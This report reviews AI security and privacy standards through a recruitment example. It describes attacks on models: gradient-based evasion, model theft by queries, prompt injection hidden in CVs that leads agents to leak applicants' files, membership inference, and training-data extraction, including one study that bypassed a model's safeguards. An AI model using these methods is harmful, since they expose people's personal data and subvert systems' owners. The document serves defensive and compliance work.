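In an evasion attack, someone changes an input to make a normally accurate model get it wrong. Stickers on a traffic sign can make a self-driving car misread it, and a spammer can choose words that get a message past a filter. The harm depends on what the model's decision controls, and can range from an unwanted email to a car crash.

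An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate which changes will do the most damage. The fast gradient sign method, published in 2014, uses this formula:

p = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, l))

Here x is an image, l is its correct label, θ is the set of model parameters, and J measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker increases the error. The method keeps only that direction and changes every pixel by the same small amount ε. The attacker adds the resulting pattern, p, to the image.

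Tiny changes work because their effects add up across many pixels. A simple model might multiply each of 1,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.5 or −0.5, and classify the image as a stop sign if the sum is above zero. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the sum reduces it by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5. An image that scored 3 now scores −2, so the model no longer classifies it as a stop sign, although a person would probably see no difference.

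Attackers who do not know the model's parameters can try many variations of an input and watch how the output changes. The OWASP AI Exchange estimates that this typically takes thousands of queries, and roughly a tenth as many for someone with full knowledge of the model. A rate limit can slow the search. If each account is limited to one query per minute, 10,000 queries from one account take about seven days, which gives the security team time to notice. But an attacker with 100 accounts could finish in 100 minutes. An attacker who has a similar model can do the whole search on that one and send the target only the finished input. These figures are rough, and a company would have to test its own model to find out how well its limits work.

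Checks for unusual inputs often miss evasion attacks, because attackers design their inputs to look normal. Looking at a series of inputs instead can help, since dozens of nearly identical images from one user suggest that the user is searching for one that fools the model. Another check runs the model on the original image and a slightly blurred copy. If the two answers differ sharply, the image may contain a calculated change that the blurring disrupted.

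Engineers can also generate misleading inputs, label them correctly and add them to the training data to make the model harder to fool. This takes a lot of extra computing and may not protect against new methods of attack. Hiding or rounding the model's confidence score gives the attacker less feedback, but the attacker can still see when the answer changes, and a doctor using a diagnostic system may need that score.

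Ordinary input validation can reject a file that is too large or has the wrong format, but a manipulated photograph passes because it is still a valid image file.

### Model theft

A thief can steal a model by copying its file from a server. Access controls and encryption protect against this, as they do for any valuable file. A thief can also send the model many queries, collect the answers and train a new model on them. This takes only an ordinary account and enough queries to cover the range of possible inputs, so a model that scores loans from five fields should be much easier to copy than a general chatbot.

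The owner of a copied model may lose a trade secret, and an attacker can use the copy to prepare other attacks, such as evasion, without facing the original's rate limits or monitoring. The copy may also lack the original's protections against producing harmful content. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, Anthropic raised this danger in February 2026 when it complained that competitors were extracting its models.

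Queries that cover the possible inputs very evenly, or look random, can be a sign of theft. But a customer testing the product thoroughly may produce the same pattern, so someone has to investigate before blocking the account. The Exchange considers this kind of theft hard to prevent if the model allows intensive use.

Owners can embed a watermark in a model, a hidden marker that helps them show that a suspected copy came from it. Watermarks work better against a stolen model file than against a model trained on the original's answers, because the thief's queries may never trigger the marker.

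Access control still reduces the number of possible thieves and helps the owner trace queries to an account, but it cannot distinguish theft from normal use when the thief is a paying customer.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the hardest of these attacks to handle with existing controls. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the instructions. The OWASP AI Exchange cites a Chevrolet chatbot that made statements with possible legal force in 2023, and a DPD chatbot that embarrassed the delivery company with offensive answers in 2024.

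In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides the instructions in something the system will read, as the applicant does by hiding text in a CV. The Exchange gives almost the same example, with white text on a white background, so the recruiter sees an ordinary CV. The applicant does not need to know the model's internals. A rate limit is little help because the first attempt may succeed.

#### Why the model follows the hidden text

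Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field meant for a name, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the program's command and the user's input to the database separately. The database then treats the input only as data, whatever it contains.

Language models have no equivalent. The chain's instructions and the applicant's CV reach the model in the same input, and the model may follow instructions in either. Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside it. The Exchange calls this input segregation and recommends it, but only as a partial defence, because the model may still follow instructions in the marked text.

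#### What filters can do

A filter can remove invisible text and search what remains for suspicious phrases. It also has to handle look-alike characters, since a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a" can hide a word from a simple search. A second language model can check for instructions that use unfamiliar wording, but this takes time and money, and a clever attacker may fool the second model too. Attackers can also put instructions in images or spread them over several messages that each look harmless.

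Filters miss some attacks and flag some harmless text. Suppose 20 of the chain's 20,000 applicants hide instructions in their CVs, and the filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest applicants. It would catch 19 of the 20 but flag about 200 honest people, some of them perhaps security specialists whose CVs describe work on prompt injection. More than 90% of the flagged applicants would have done nothing wrong. The chain should therefore have a recruiter review flagged CVs instead of rejecting them automatically. It should also measure the filter's error rates separately for each language it accepts, because accuracy can vary between languages.

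#### Limiting the damage

Since some attacks will get through, the Exchange recommends seven layers of defence. Two of them, training the model to resist manipulation and filtering its inputs and outputs, make an attack less likely to succeed. The other five limit what a successful attack can do. They are human approval for selected actions, automated checks on behaviour, and three increasingly narrow ways of granting permissions.

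For example, the simplest way to set permissions for an assistant that summarises email is to give it the same rights as its user, but these may include far more than it needs. A narrower approach lets it only read email. An even narrower one gives the component that writes the summary no access to the mail server. If the assistant also has to send the summary, the user can check the text and the recipients first. An automated check could stop the assistant if it tried to send a thousand messages.

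Human approval works only in moderation. People who have to approve dozens of harmless requests a day soon stop reading them.

The retail chain's best protection is probably to let the ranking model only return a score. A successful injection would then move one applicant up the list and push others down, and a recruiter who read the CV could correct the ranking. Least privilege, the familiar rule that a program should have only the rights it needs, limits the harm even when nobody notices the attack.

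### How far ISO/IEC 27002 goes

The OWASP AI Exchange compares its own controls with those in ISO/IEC 27002. It finds that the controls on logging (8.15) and monitoring (8.16) also cover AI, although they do not describe the patterns that indicate an attack on a model. The controls on access and identity (including 5.15, 5.16 and 8.3) fully cover access to a model. But it finds no control for rate limiting, so a company could apply every control in the standard and still let one user send unlimited queries.

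| Attack | Familiar controls that help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Access control, supplier security, logging | Harmful examples from an approved source |
| Evasion | Input validation, monitoring | Valid inputs that exploit what the model has learned |
| Model theft | Access control, encryption, monitoring | Copying through an authorised customer's queries |
| Direct prompt injection | Access control, input validation, monitoring | Harmful instructions that users can phrase in endless ways |
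| Indirect prompt injection | Input validation, least privilege | Documents that the model treats as instructions |

The Exchange lists several techniques, including adversarial training and the detection of unusual inputs, as not yet covered by ISO/IEC standards. Those remarks do not mention ISO/IEC 27090 and may be out of date now that that standard exists.

### Is the standard too narrow?

Gary Hinson, the security consultant behind ISO27001security and its publisher IsecT, complains that the standard deals mainly with deliberate attacks and largely ignores insider threats and accidents such as bugs, design flaws and power problems. IsecT's *AI security standard 27090* cites Clause 5, which opens with attacks.

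The change from "failures" to "compromises" in the scope supports this complaint, because it moved the emphasis away from problems that occur without an attacker. The change came late, as the ISO/IEC (2025) draft still used "failures".

The criticism about insiders is less convincing if a company also follows ISO/IEC 27001. An employee who poisons the hiring records does much the same thing as an outside attacker, and separation of duties and logging work against both. Some of these controls also help with accidents. For example, a provenance check can reveal that someone imported the wrong spreadsheet.

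A team that looked only for attacks would miss other failures, such as the ranking system's error over career gaps. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 is the better tool for finding them. Hinson's criticism therefore applies most strongly to a company that treats ISO/IEC 27090 as a complete guide to AI risk.

Hinson also points out that the standard addresses threats that matter to the owner of an AI system. It does not cover criminals who use AI to attack other people. That seems a reasonable limit for a guide to protecting AI systems, but a company will need to look elsewhere for advice on AI-assisted fraud.

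Another objection is that the standard emphasizes detection. ISO27001security notes that passive controls can work against attacks that nobody has detected. For example, narrow permissions protect the retail chain from prompt injection even if its filter misses the hidden text.

### The cost of a slow process

Work on the standard began in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and took about four years. Van der Veer founded the Exchange in the same year, and it has been open to continuous revision. Hinson acknowledges that agreement on an ISO standard takes three years or more and that AI is especially difficult to standardise. The Exchange can be updated faster partly because national bodies do not have to vote on its changes.

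The delay probably matters less for evasion and poisoning, whose basic principles are older than the project. The formula for evasion above was eight years old when work on the standard began. The delay matters more for newer kinds of system, especially AI agents. Hinson expects ISO to improve the standard in later editions, but until then organisations will need other sources for recent developments.

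### AI agents

An AI agent is a system whose model can trigger actions, such as sending emails or changing files, without a person approving each one. ISO27001security's outline shows no clause or annex devoted to agents, and neither ISO's abstract nor the official scope reproduced by ISS mentions them. There is also no public sign that the standard treats an agent's chain of actions separately. However, the scope includes agents because it covers AI systems in general, and advice on prompt injection and output injection is relevant to them.

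Cowper (2026), in *Agentic AI Security Gaps in ISO/IEC 27090*, makes the stronger claim that the final draft leaves such chains outside its scope. According to Cowper, the draft has no category for replay attacks, in which someone resubmits a valid message from an earlier step to make an agent act on it again. Cowper adds that Clause 7 mentions audit logs without specifying their format or how to protect them from tampering. If this reading is correct, the published text probably has the same gaps, because the committee could not change the technical content after the final vote.

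However, Cowper has a commercial interest in the argument and presents a product feature as the answer to each of the four gaps. In addition, a guidance standard does not need to prescribe a log format. The brief gives a company some useful questions to ask about its AI agents, but it is weak evidence that the standard excludes agents.

The OWASP AI Exchange has much more on agents. It warns about a combination sometimes called the "lethal trifecta": an agent reads content that an attacker controls, has access to sensitive data and can send data out. Suppose the retail chain replaces its ranking model with an agent that reads CVs, looks up other applicants' files and emails candidates. A hidden instruction in one CV could make the agent send those files to an outsider. This attack would fail if the chain removed the agent's access to the files or its ability to send email.

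Agents can also pass an attack on. A hidden instruction may lead an agent with few rights to ask one with more rights to act for it. If an agent saves the instruction in a shared document or its memory, the instruction may affect later sessions too. Login checks will not stop this, because a manipulated agent still has a valid identity.

The Exchange therefore advises companies to enforce permissions in the software around the agent rather than rely on instructions in its prompt. They should log which tools the agent used, what it used them on and who approved each use. They also need a way to cut off its access that doesn't depend on the agent responding, because a compromised agent can keep acting while staff investigate. The retail chain probably has an incident procedure for blocking an employee's account, and it should test whether the same procedure would stop an agent halfway through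 a batch of emails.

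## ISO/IEC 27091 and 27701: personal data in AI systems

ISO/IEC 27091 gives organisations guidance on finding and treating the privacy risks of an AI system. ISO/IEC 27701 sets certifiable requirements for managing personal data, whether or not AI is involved. The retail chain needs both, because ISO/IEC 27701 supplies the procedures for handling applicants' data and ISO/IEC 27091 covers the risks to that data once a model has been trained on it.

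Work on ISO/IEC 27091 began in February 2023, according to *Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2025), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. The SC 27 group responsible for it specialises in identity management and privacy technologies, and a different group wrote ISO/IEC 27090. National bodies had until 25 February 2026 to vote on the Draft International Standard (DIS), and the final draft followed in July. The standard had apparently not been published by early December 2026, since ISO27001security still listed it as a draft in November. Public descriptions of its contents are based on the DIS.

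That draft had 31 pages. ISO27001security outlines three main clauses:

- Clause 5 is a framework for privacy analysis. It follows the usual steps of risk management: identify the privacy risks, analyse them, evaluate them and treat them.
- Clause 6 covers the privacy of AI models. It discusses attacks such as membership inference, training-data extraction and model inversion, along with poisoning and insiders, and gives general advice on controls.
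- Clause 7 covers privacy engineering across the life cycle.

Annex A adds detail on the analysis, and Annex B is a template for describing a use case. For the ranking system, a useful description would include whose data the model was trained on, who can query it and what it returns, because each affects which attacks are possible.

ISO/IEC 27090 also covers membership inference and model inversion, so the chain's security and privacy teams could end up assessing the same attack twice. They would be looking for different harms, though, because a leak that does little damage to the company could still lead to an applicant losing their current job.

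### Membership inference

Suppose the chain fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further) on past applications so that the model can draft replies to candidates. A rival employer, which already has its own employees' CVs, wants to know which of them have applied to the chain.

The rival gives the model a CV and measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicts the text. For a text x made up of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is:

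L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to each token, given the ones before it. A low loss may mean that the model was trained on the CV, or only that the CV is full of stock phrases. To tell which, the rival runs the same CV through a reference model that wasn't trained on the chain's data, such as the original model before fine-tuning. If the chain's model predicts the CV better than the reference model does, by more than a threshold the rival sets, the CV was probably in the training data.

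*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested a refined attack on eleven datasets. The attack compares the fine-tuned model with a reference model over many short stretches of text instead of taking one average. Researchers usually measure such attacks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. On six of the datasets, the new attack averaged 0.826, against 0.754 for the best earlier method. Attacks without a reference model reached only about 0.6.

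An average like this can hide how useful an attack is, because the rival mostly cares about whether the people it flags really applied. On one dataset, the attack found 19.8% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. If the rival tested 1,000 CVs and 100 of those people had applied to the chain, an attack this accurate would flag about 20 applicants and 9 other people. The rival would miss most of the applicants, but about two thirds of the people it flagged would have applied.

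The results for pretrained models are very different. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested attacks on the Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection of text in a known order. It used versions saved shortly before the end of the first pass through the data, and compared texts already used in training with texts due to come later. No attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

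Fine-tuning probably makes the attack easier because the dataset is small and the model is often trained on it several times. The Pythia result is reassuring about text that a small model was trained on once, but it is little evidence about repeated records or much larger models.

Many older results are hard to interpret because the members and non-members came from different sources. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that scored 93.8 out of 100 on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. A classifier that used only the recordings' acoustic features, with no access to the model, scored 99.8. The attack may therefore have detected differences between the recordings rather than what the model remembered. If a vendor gives the chain a membership inference score, good or bad, the chain should ask for the score of a similar test run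 without the model.

### Training-data extraction

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to produce it.

The attacker first has the model generate a large amount of text, either from open-ended prompts or from the beginning of a document it may have memorised. The attacker then picks out the passages most likely to be copies, such as those the model produces with unusual confidence, and checks them against other sources where possible.

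The best-known test on a commercial product is reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. Eventually the model stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced passages from its training data. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text in a large collection of web text. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries. About 17% of the outputs they examined contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

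OpenAI has since restricted that prompt, and the model is long out of date, but later models have the same problem. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 96% of one Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. However, a famous novel probably appears many times in training data, unlike a typical CV. Repetition makes memorisation much more likely, so removing duplicate applications before training is an easy precaution.

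A model that returns only a score, like the chain's ranking model, cannot recite a CV. The model that drafts replies can.

### Model inversion

Model inversion reconstructs information about a person from a model's outputs or internal values. The classic attack, published by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart in 2015, targeted a face recognition model. The attacker starts with a blank image and the name of a person the model recognises. The model outputs a confidence score for whether the image shows that person, and the attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score until it stops rising.

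Fredrikson and colleagues tested the attack using 400 photographs of 40 people. When crowd workers were shown a reconstructed face and asked to find the person among several photographs, the most skilled were right up to 95% of the time. A reconstructed face is closer to a typical picture of the person than to any single training photograph. The attack works best where each category is one individual. Against a model that sorts applicants into "suitable" and "unsuitable", it would produce only a blurred average.

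A more recent experiment matters more to companies that search documents with AI, because their systems often store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess the original text from its embedding, then repeatedly correct the guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the original one. They recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, as well as full names from clinical notes.

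If the chain keeps embeddings of its applicants' CVs, it should therefore protect and delete the embeddings like the CVs themselves. Deleting only the CVs would probably leave much of the personal data in place.

### What ISO/IEC 27701 asks for

The 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 27701 no longer extends ISO/IEC 27001 and has its own clauses on leadership, risk assessment, audits and improvement, as the contents list in ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) shows. A company without a certified information security management system still has to deal with security, because the clause on risk treatment refers to an information security programme and one of the three tables of controls covers security.

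The other two tables correspond to roles. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's instructions. The sample of the draft European supplement, prEN 17926, published by iTeh Standards, lists the controller controls in four groups:

- Conditions for collection and processing include recording a purpose and a lawful basis, obtaining consent where necessary, and assessing the impact on privacy.
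- Obligations to individuals include informing them, handling objections, correcting or erasing their data, telling third parties about such changes, and dealing with automated decisions.
- Privacy by design and by default includes collecting no more than necessary, setting retention periods, and de-identifying or deleting data at the end of processing.
- Sharing and transfer include recording the basis for sending data to another country.

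Processors have fewer duties. In the 2019 edition, they had to process data only for the purposes in the customer's instructions, help the customer meet its obligations to individuals, return or dispose of the data, and disclose their subcontractors. The new edition probably keeps most of these duties, since DNV describes that edition's requirements and guidance as drawn from existing standards.

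An AI vendor can easily become both a processor and a controller of the same data. The vendor of the ranking model is a processor when it scores CVs for the chain. If it also uses those CVs to improve a model it sells to other retailers, it is serving its own purpose and would normally be a controller for that use. It would then need its own lawful basis, even if its contract with the chain calls it a processor.

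The European draft goes further than ISO/IEC 27701 on impact assessments. It would require a company to involve its data protection officer and to explain why high-risk processing is necessary and proportionate. If high risks remained, the company would have to consult the authorities before starting the processing. The draft also calls for a way to restrict the use of someone's data during a dispute, ideally through technical measures such as labels. A label can keep a record out of the next training run but doesn't change a model already trained on it.

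DNV says the 2025 edition is clearer about managing personal data within AI. The detailed guidance may be clearer, but the contents list has no clause or annex devoted to AI.

### Controls from ISO/IEC 29151

ISO/IEC 29151 is a catalogue of controls for data controllers. Its main clauses follow ISO/IEC 27002 control by control and add advice where personal data requires it. According to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), many of the controls need no extra advice. Annex A adds privacy-specific controls in twelve categories, one for general policy and eleven for principles such as consent, data minimisation and accountability. The main change in the 2026 edition was to align the catalogue with the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002.

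A company with a PIMS already has a set of controls in ISO/IEC 27701, which includes an annex mapping them to ISO/IEC 29151. The ISO/IEC 29151 catalogue may be more useful to a company without a PIMS, and its April 2025 draft was aimed particularly at such organisations.

For the retail chain, the relevant entries include information deletion, data masking and the prevention of data leaks. The introduction also lists employment among the settings it considers. But the contents list, like that of ISO/IEC 27701, does not mention models or training, so the chain would have to work out for itself that "information deletion" might apply to embeddings and saved copies of a model.

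The table compares the duties in a PIMS with what the DIS of ISO/IEC 27091 adds, as far as ISO27001security's description goes.

| Duty | What a PIMS already covers | What ISO/IEC 27091 adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and lawful basis | A recorded purpose and basis for each use, including training | Discussion of AI tools for managing consent, but little on whether to build the system at all |
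| Impact assessment | When to assess, and the risks to individuals | Attacks that reveal training data through the model |
| Data minimisation | Limits on collection, retention and use | Anonymisation and pseudonymisation as protection against those attacks |
| Security | Access control, suppliers, incidents | Limits on access to the model; filters on its inputs and outputs; federated learning |
| Monitoring | Internal audits and reviews | Discussion of using AI to help with audits and monitoring, and to detect and respond to privacy violations |
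| Erasure | A procedure for receiving and answering requests | No adequate answer for a model that has already learned from the data |

### De-identification before training

Removing personal data before training is easier than erasing it from a trained model, and two standards help companies do this. ISO/IEC 20889, from 2018, defines and classifies the techniques, including suppression, pseudonymisation, generalisation, randomisation and synthetic data. It also describes formal ways to measure the result. ISO/IEC 27559, from 2022, provides a process for using them. The organisation assesses the setting in which it will release the data, then the data itself, then how easily someone could identify a person in it. It also has to manage the risk afterwards, because new datasets can make old ones easier to link.

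K-anonymity, one of the measures in ISO/IEC 20889, requires every combination of potentially identifying details in a table to match at least k people. Suppose the chain replaces exact ages with ten-year bands and full postcodes with towns, so that each combination of age, town and last job matches at least five applicants. Someone who knows those three facts about an applicant then has at most a one in five chance of picking the right row. But if everyone in a matching group has the same health condition, that person can still learn the applicant's condition without knowing which row is theirs.

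This works for a table because the chain can list the columns that might identify someone. It can't make such a list for a CV, where deleting the name and address may still leave a sentence such as "I coached the town's women's rowing team to its first national title", which anyone with a search engine could trace to one person. Deleting every unusual detail would make the CV useless for judging the applicant.

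Language models have made the problem worse because they can draw on clues that look harmless on their own. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as location, age and occupation. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Even after a commercial tool had anonymised the comments, the models could still infer many of the details. The experiment measured how well models infer personal attributes rather than names, but an attacker could use those attributes to find a matching profile elsewhere.

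Removing names from CVs is still worthwhile, because it makes casual misuse harder and stops a model from memorising names, but the chain should not call the result anonymous without testing it. ISO/IEC is also drafting a standard, ISO/IEC 10267, on estimating how easily someone could re-identify people in a de-identified dataset, though it describes itself as high-level advice.

### Erasure after training

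A rejected applicant might ask the chain to erase their data after it has used their CV to fine-tune the model that drafts replies. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in several situations, such as when the company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The right has exceptions, and the company normally has one month to respond.

The chain can delete the CV, its embedding and the copy in the training set. If it has sent the data to the vendor, it must generally pass on the deletion request. Deleting the data does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

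#### Retraining

Retraining without the CV is the only option that clearly removes its influence. This is too slow for a large language model, but fine-tuning a small one on 20,000 applications may take a few hours. The chain could collect the month's requests, remove the records they cover and retrain once. It would also have to delete the old versions, including backups. A company that can retrain this easily has little reason to choose a weaker method.

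#### Machine unlearning

Approximate unlearning is faster. For example, engineers can briefly train the finished model to raise its loss on the text whose influence they want to remove.

Removing what a language model has learned about particular people appears to be difficult. In 2024, Maini and colleagues built a test called TOFU from 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned models on all the pairs, then tried to make them forget some of the authors. Because the authors were fictional, the researchers could compare the results with a model that had never learned about the ones to be forgotten. None of the methods they tried came close to matching that model without damaging what else the models knew.

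Some apparent successes in unlearning are also easy to undo. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues stored the parameters of models that had been through unlearning with less precision, a routine way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, the models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before this step and 83% after it. The changes that unlearning made to the parameters were apparently too small to survive rounding.

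Newer methods may do better, and unlearning could still reduce the risk where retraining is impossible. But the chain should test the version it runs, and it should not tell the applicant that their data is gone just because the model no longer answers one question about them.

#### Output filtering

A filter blocks outputs that contain the person's data and leaves the model unchanged. It is quick to install and works on a model the company cannot retrain.

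Ippolito and colleagues tested output filtering in 2022 with a filter that blocked every exact copy of training text. They could still extract the information by asking for it in a slightly different form, such as in capital letters. A filter that blocks one person's data also has to store something that identifies them, and it may block harmless outputs about others with the same name. It doesn't protect against someone who obtains the model file or uses membership inference.

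#### Arguing that the model holds no personal data

The company can also argue that a model contains only numerical parameters, so there is no personal data to erase. Hamburg's data protection authority argued similarly in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data, so people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model.

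The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a more cautious position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. The Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract training data about individuals directly from the model and that queries would produce such data, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board lists membership inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training data among the attacks a company's tests may need to cover.

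The argument therefore depends largely on evidence. A ranking formula with 50 weights, fitted to 20,000 applications, may well count as anonymous. The fine-tuned model that drafts replies is less likely to, because membership inference works well on similar models. The chain would need records of its tests, because an authority that cannot confirm from the documentation that the model is anonymous may conclude that the company has not met its duty of accountability.

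A company that loses the argument does not automatically have to delete the model. The French authority, CNIL, said in 2025 guidance that a company should retrain a model that contains personal data unless this is disproportionate, in which case it may use other measures, such as effective output filters. The Board's opinion says that authorities can order the erasure of a dataset or even a model developed with unlawfully processed data, if this is proportionate. So a filter may be an acceptable solution for the developer of a huge model but a poor one for the chain, which could retrain its model overnight.

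Retraining also depends on provenance records that show which applications went into which version of the model.

### Is ISO/IEC 27091 too academic?

In *ISO/IEC 27091 AI privacy DIS* (2025), Hinson, of ISO27001security, described the draft as useful general guidance for people who design AI systems, but called it "rather academic and constrained". He complained that it paid too little attention to strategy, compliance, incident management, AI-assisted fraud and society's loss of control over personal data. He also raised the issues of staff who use AI tools without permission and what happens to valuable data when an AI company collapses. He acknowledged that he had based these opinions on a "brief skim-reading".

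Much of the list does not belong in ISO/IEC 27091. ISO/IEC 27701 already covers compliance and incidents, and the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 covers effects on society. Repeating that material would lengthen ISO/IEC 27091 without helping the chain much. AI-assisted phishing is a serious problem, but it does not arise from the personal data in the chain's own models.

These attacks are partly academic. Membership inference has mostly worked in experiments where researchers knew the training data and could see the model's probabilities, and there is little public evidence that criminals use it. Extraction is harder to dismiss, since Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from a product that millions of people were using. Both attacks matter even to a company that is never attacked, because European authorities expect it to consider them when it claims that a model is anonymous.

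Staff use of unapproved AI tools is a more practical gap. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a public chatbot may expose more personal data than a membership inference attack would. The chain needs rules for staff and an approved alternative to public chatbots, and its PIMS is the natural place for both.

Hinson's strongest point is about erasure. The chain is much more likely to receive a deletion request than a sophisticated attack, and a guide to privacy in AI should help it choose between retraining and the alternatives. The committee may have added such advice after the DIS vote. The next edition of ISO/IEC 27555, on deleting personal data, is planned for mid-2027 and may also help. According to ISO27001security, under the draft, the data an organisation has to manage can include personal data inside a model or inferred from one. But the current edition does not cover specific deletion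 mechanisms, so the chain may still have to look elsewhere for a way to remove an applicant's data from a model.

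## EN 304 223 and prEN 18282: European security requirements for AI

ISO/IEC 27090 gives companies optional guidance on protecting AI systems from attack, while two European texts on the same subject contain requirements. EN 304 223 sets a security baseline for AI systems in general and is free to download. prEN 18282 is a draft for providers of high-risk AI systems, who will have to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act.

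Both standards matter to the retail chain. Its ranking system needs the baseline protections, and Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that recruitment tools that screen or rank applicants are high-risk under the Act.

### The 13 principles of EN 304 223

ETSI published an earlier version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. The text, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), groups its principles into five phases:

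| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
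| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Each principle has numbered provisions. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a requirement ("shall") and the rest are only recommendations. Some of the measures that are only recommended are surprising. A deployer has to log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs for signs of an attack is only recommended, so a company could conform even if nobody read its logs. Building in human oversight and repeating the security tests after a major update are also only recommended.

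The duties to keep an inventory and to test the system before use both come under secure development. A company that buys its AI might wrongly assume from the name that this phase concerns only the vendor.

### Developers, system operators and data custodians

EN 304 223 names the parties responsible for each duty:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system.
- System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. This is the standard's term for deployers, although it also includes firms that deploy AI for others under contract.
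- Data custodians control who may use the data, look after its integrity and set the policies for its use.

One organisation can have several roles. The vendor of the ranking system is its developer, and the chain is both its system operator and a data custodian for the CVs and past hiring records. When the chain fine-tunes the model that drafts replies to candidates, it also becomes a developer. It must then keep a separate environment for that work and keep private training data within the training and development environments.

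Provision 5.1.2-5 requires data custodians to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data, which gives them a reason to object to a project. If a recruitment team wanted to train a model on employees' sick-leave records, the custodian of those records would have to consider whether that use was appropriate.

The standard describes two more groups, mainly as people to inform and protect. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, in this case the recruiters. Affected entities are people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. A rejected applicant doesn't use the ranking system but is directly affected by it, so on a literal reading the applicant belongs to neither group. This may be a drafting mistake, but it means the chain has to tell recruiters how the system uses their data, while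 applicants have to rely on data protection law for the same information.

### Eight requirements for a deployer

The eight provisions below bind a system operator. EN 304 223 does not specify what evidence an auditor should accept. ETSI covers conformity assessment separately, in TS 104 216. The last column lists suggested evidence that should persuade a sceptical auditor assessing the retail chain.

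| Provision | What the chain has to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-1 | Keep a comprehensive inventory of its assets and how they connect | A list of model versions, prompts, CV stores, embeddings and connected systems that matches what is actually running |
| 5.1.2-6 | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess their risks | An export of current permissions with a reason for each, and a failed attempt to open payroll files from the tool's account |
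| 5.2.5-2 | Test the system before deployment, with the developer's support | A dated report on the version that went live, including tests with instructions hidden in CVs |
| 5.2.2-5 | Create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Notes from an exercise in which staff cut off the system and carried on recruiting without it |
| 5.2.3-4 | Tell end-users before updating a model | A message to recruiters dated before the update |
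| 5.3.1-1 | Tell end-users where and how their data will be used, accessed and stored | A notice that agrees with the actual data flows and the vendor's contract |
| 5.4.2-1 | Log system and user actions | Logs that let an investigator follow one CV from upload to decision |
| 5.5.1-2 | When retiring a system, involve data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration | Deletion records for every copy in the inventory, with the vendor's confirmation |

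Much of this evidence depends on the inventory. If the chain forgot to list its embeddings, nobody would delete them when the system was retired, but the deletion records would look complete. An auditor should therefore start with the running systems and check whether they appear in the inventory, because checking only the listed items would never reveal a missing one.

The testing requirement allows weak tests because it does not name any attacks or set a pass mark. A chain that tried three harmless CVs could claim to have tested its system. Provision 5.1.2-2, by contrast, requires developers and system operators to ensure that their systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks. Read strictly, that would rule out any language model that reads CVs from strangers, since no known defence stops every prompt injection. A later provision states that AI systems remain riskier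 even after a company applies controls, so an auditor would probably accept reasonable protection against likely attacks.

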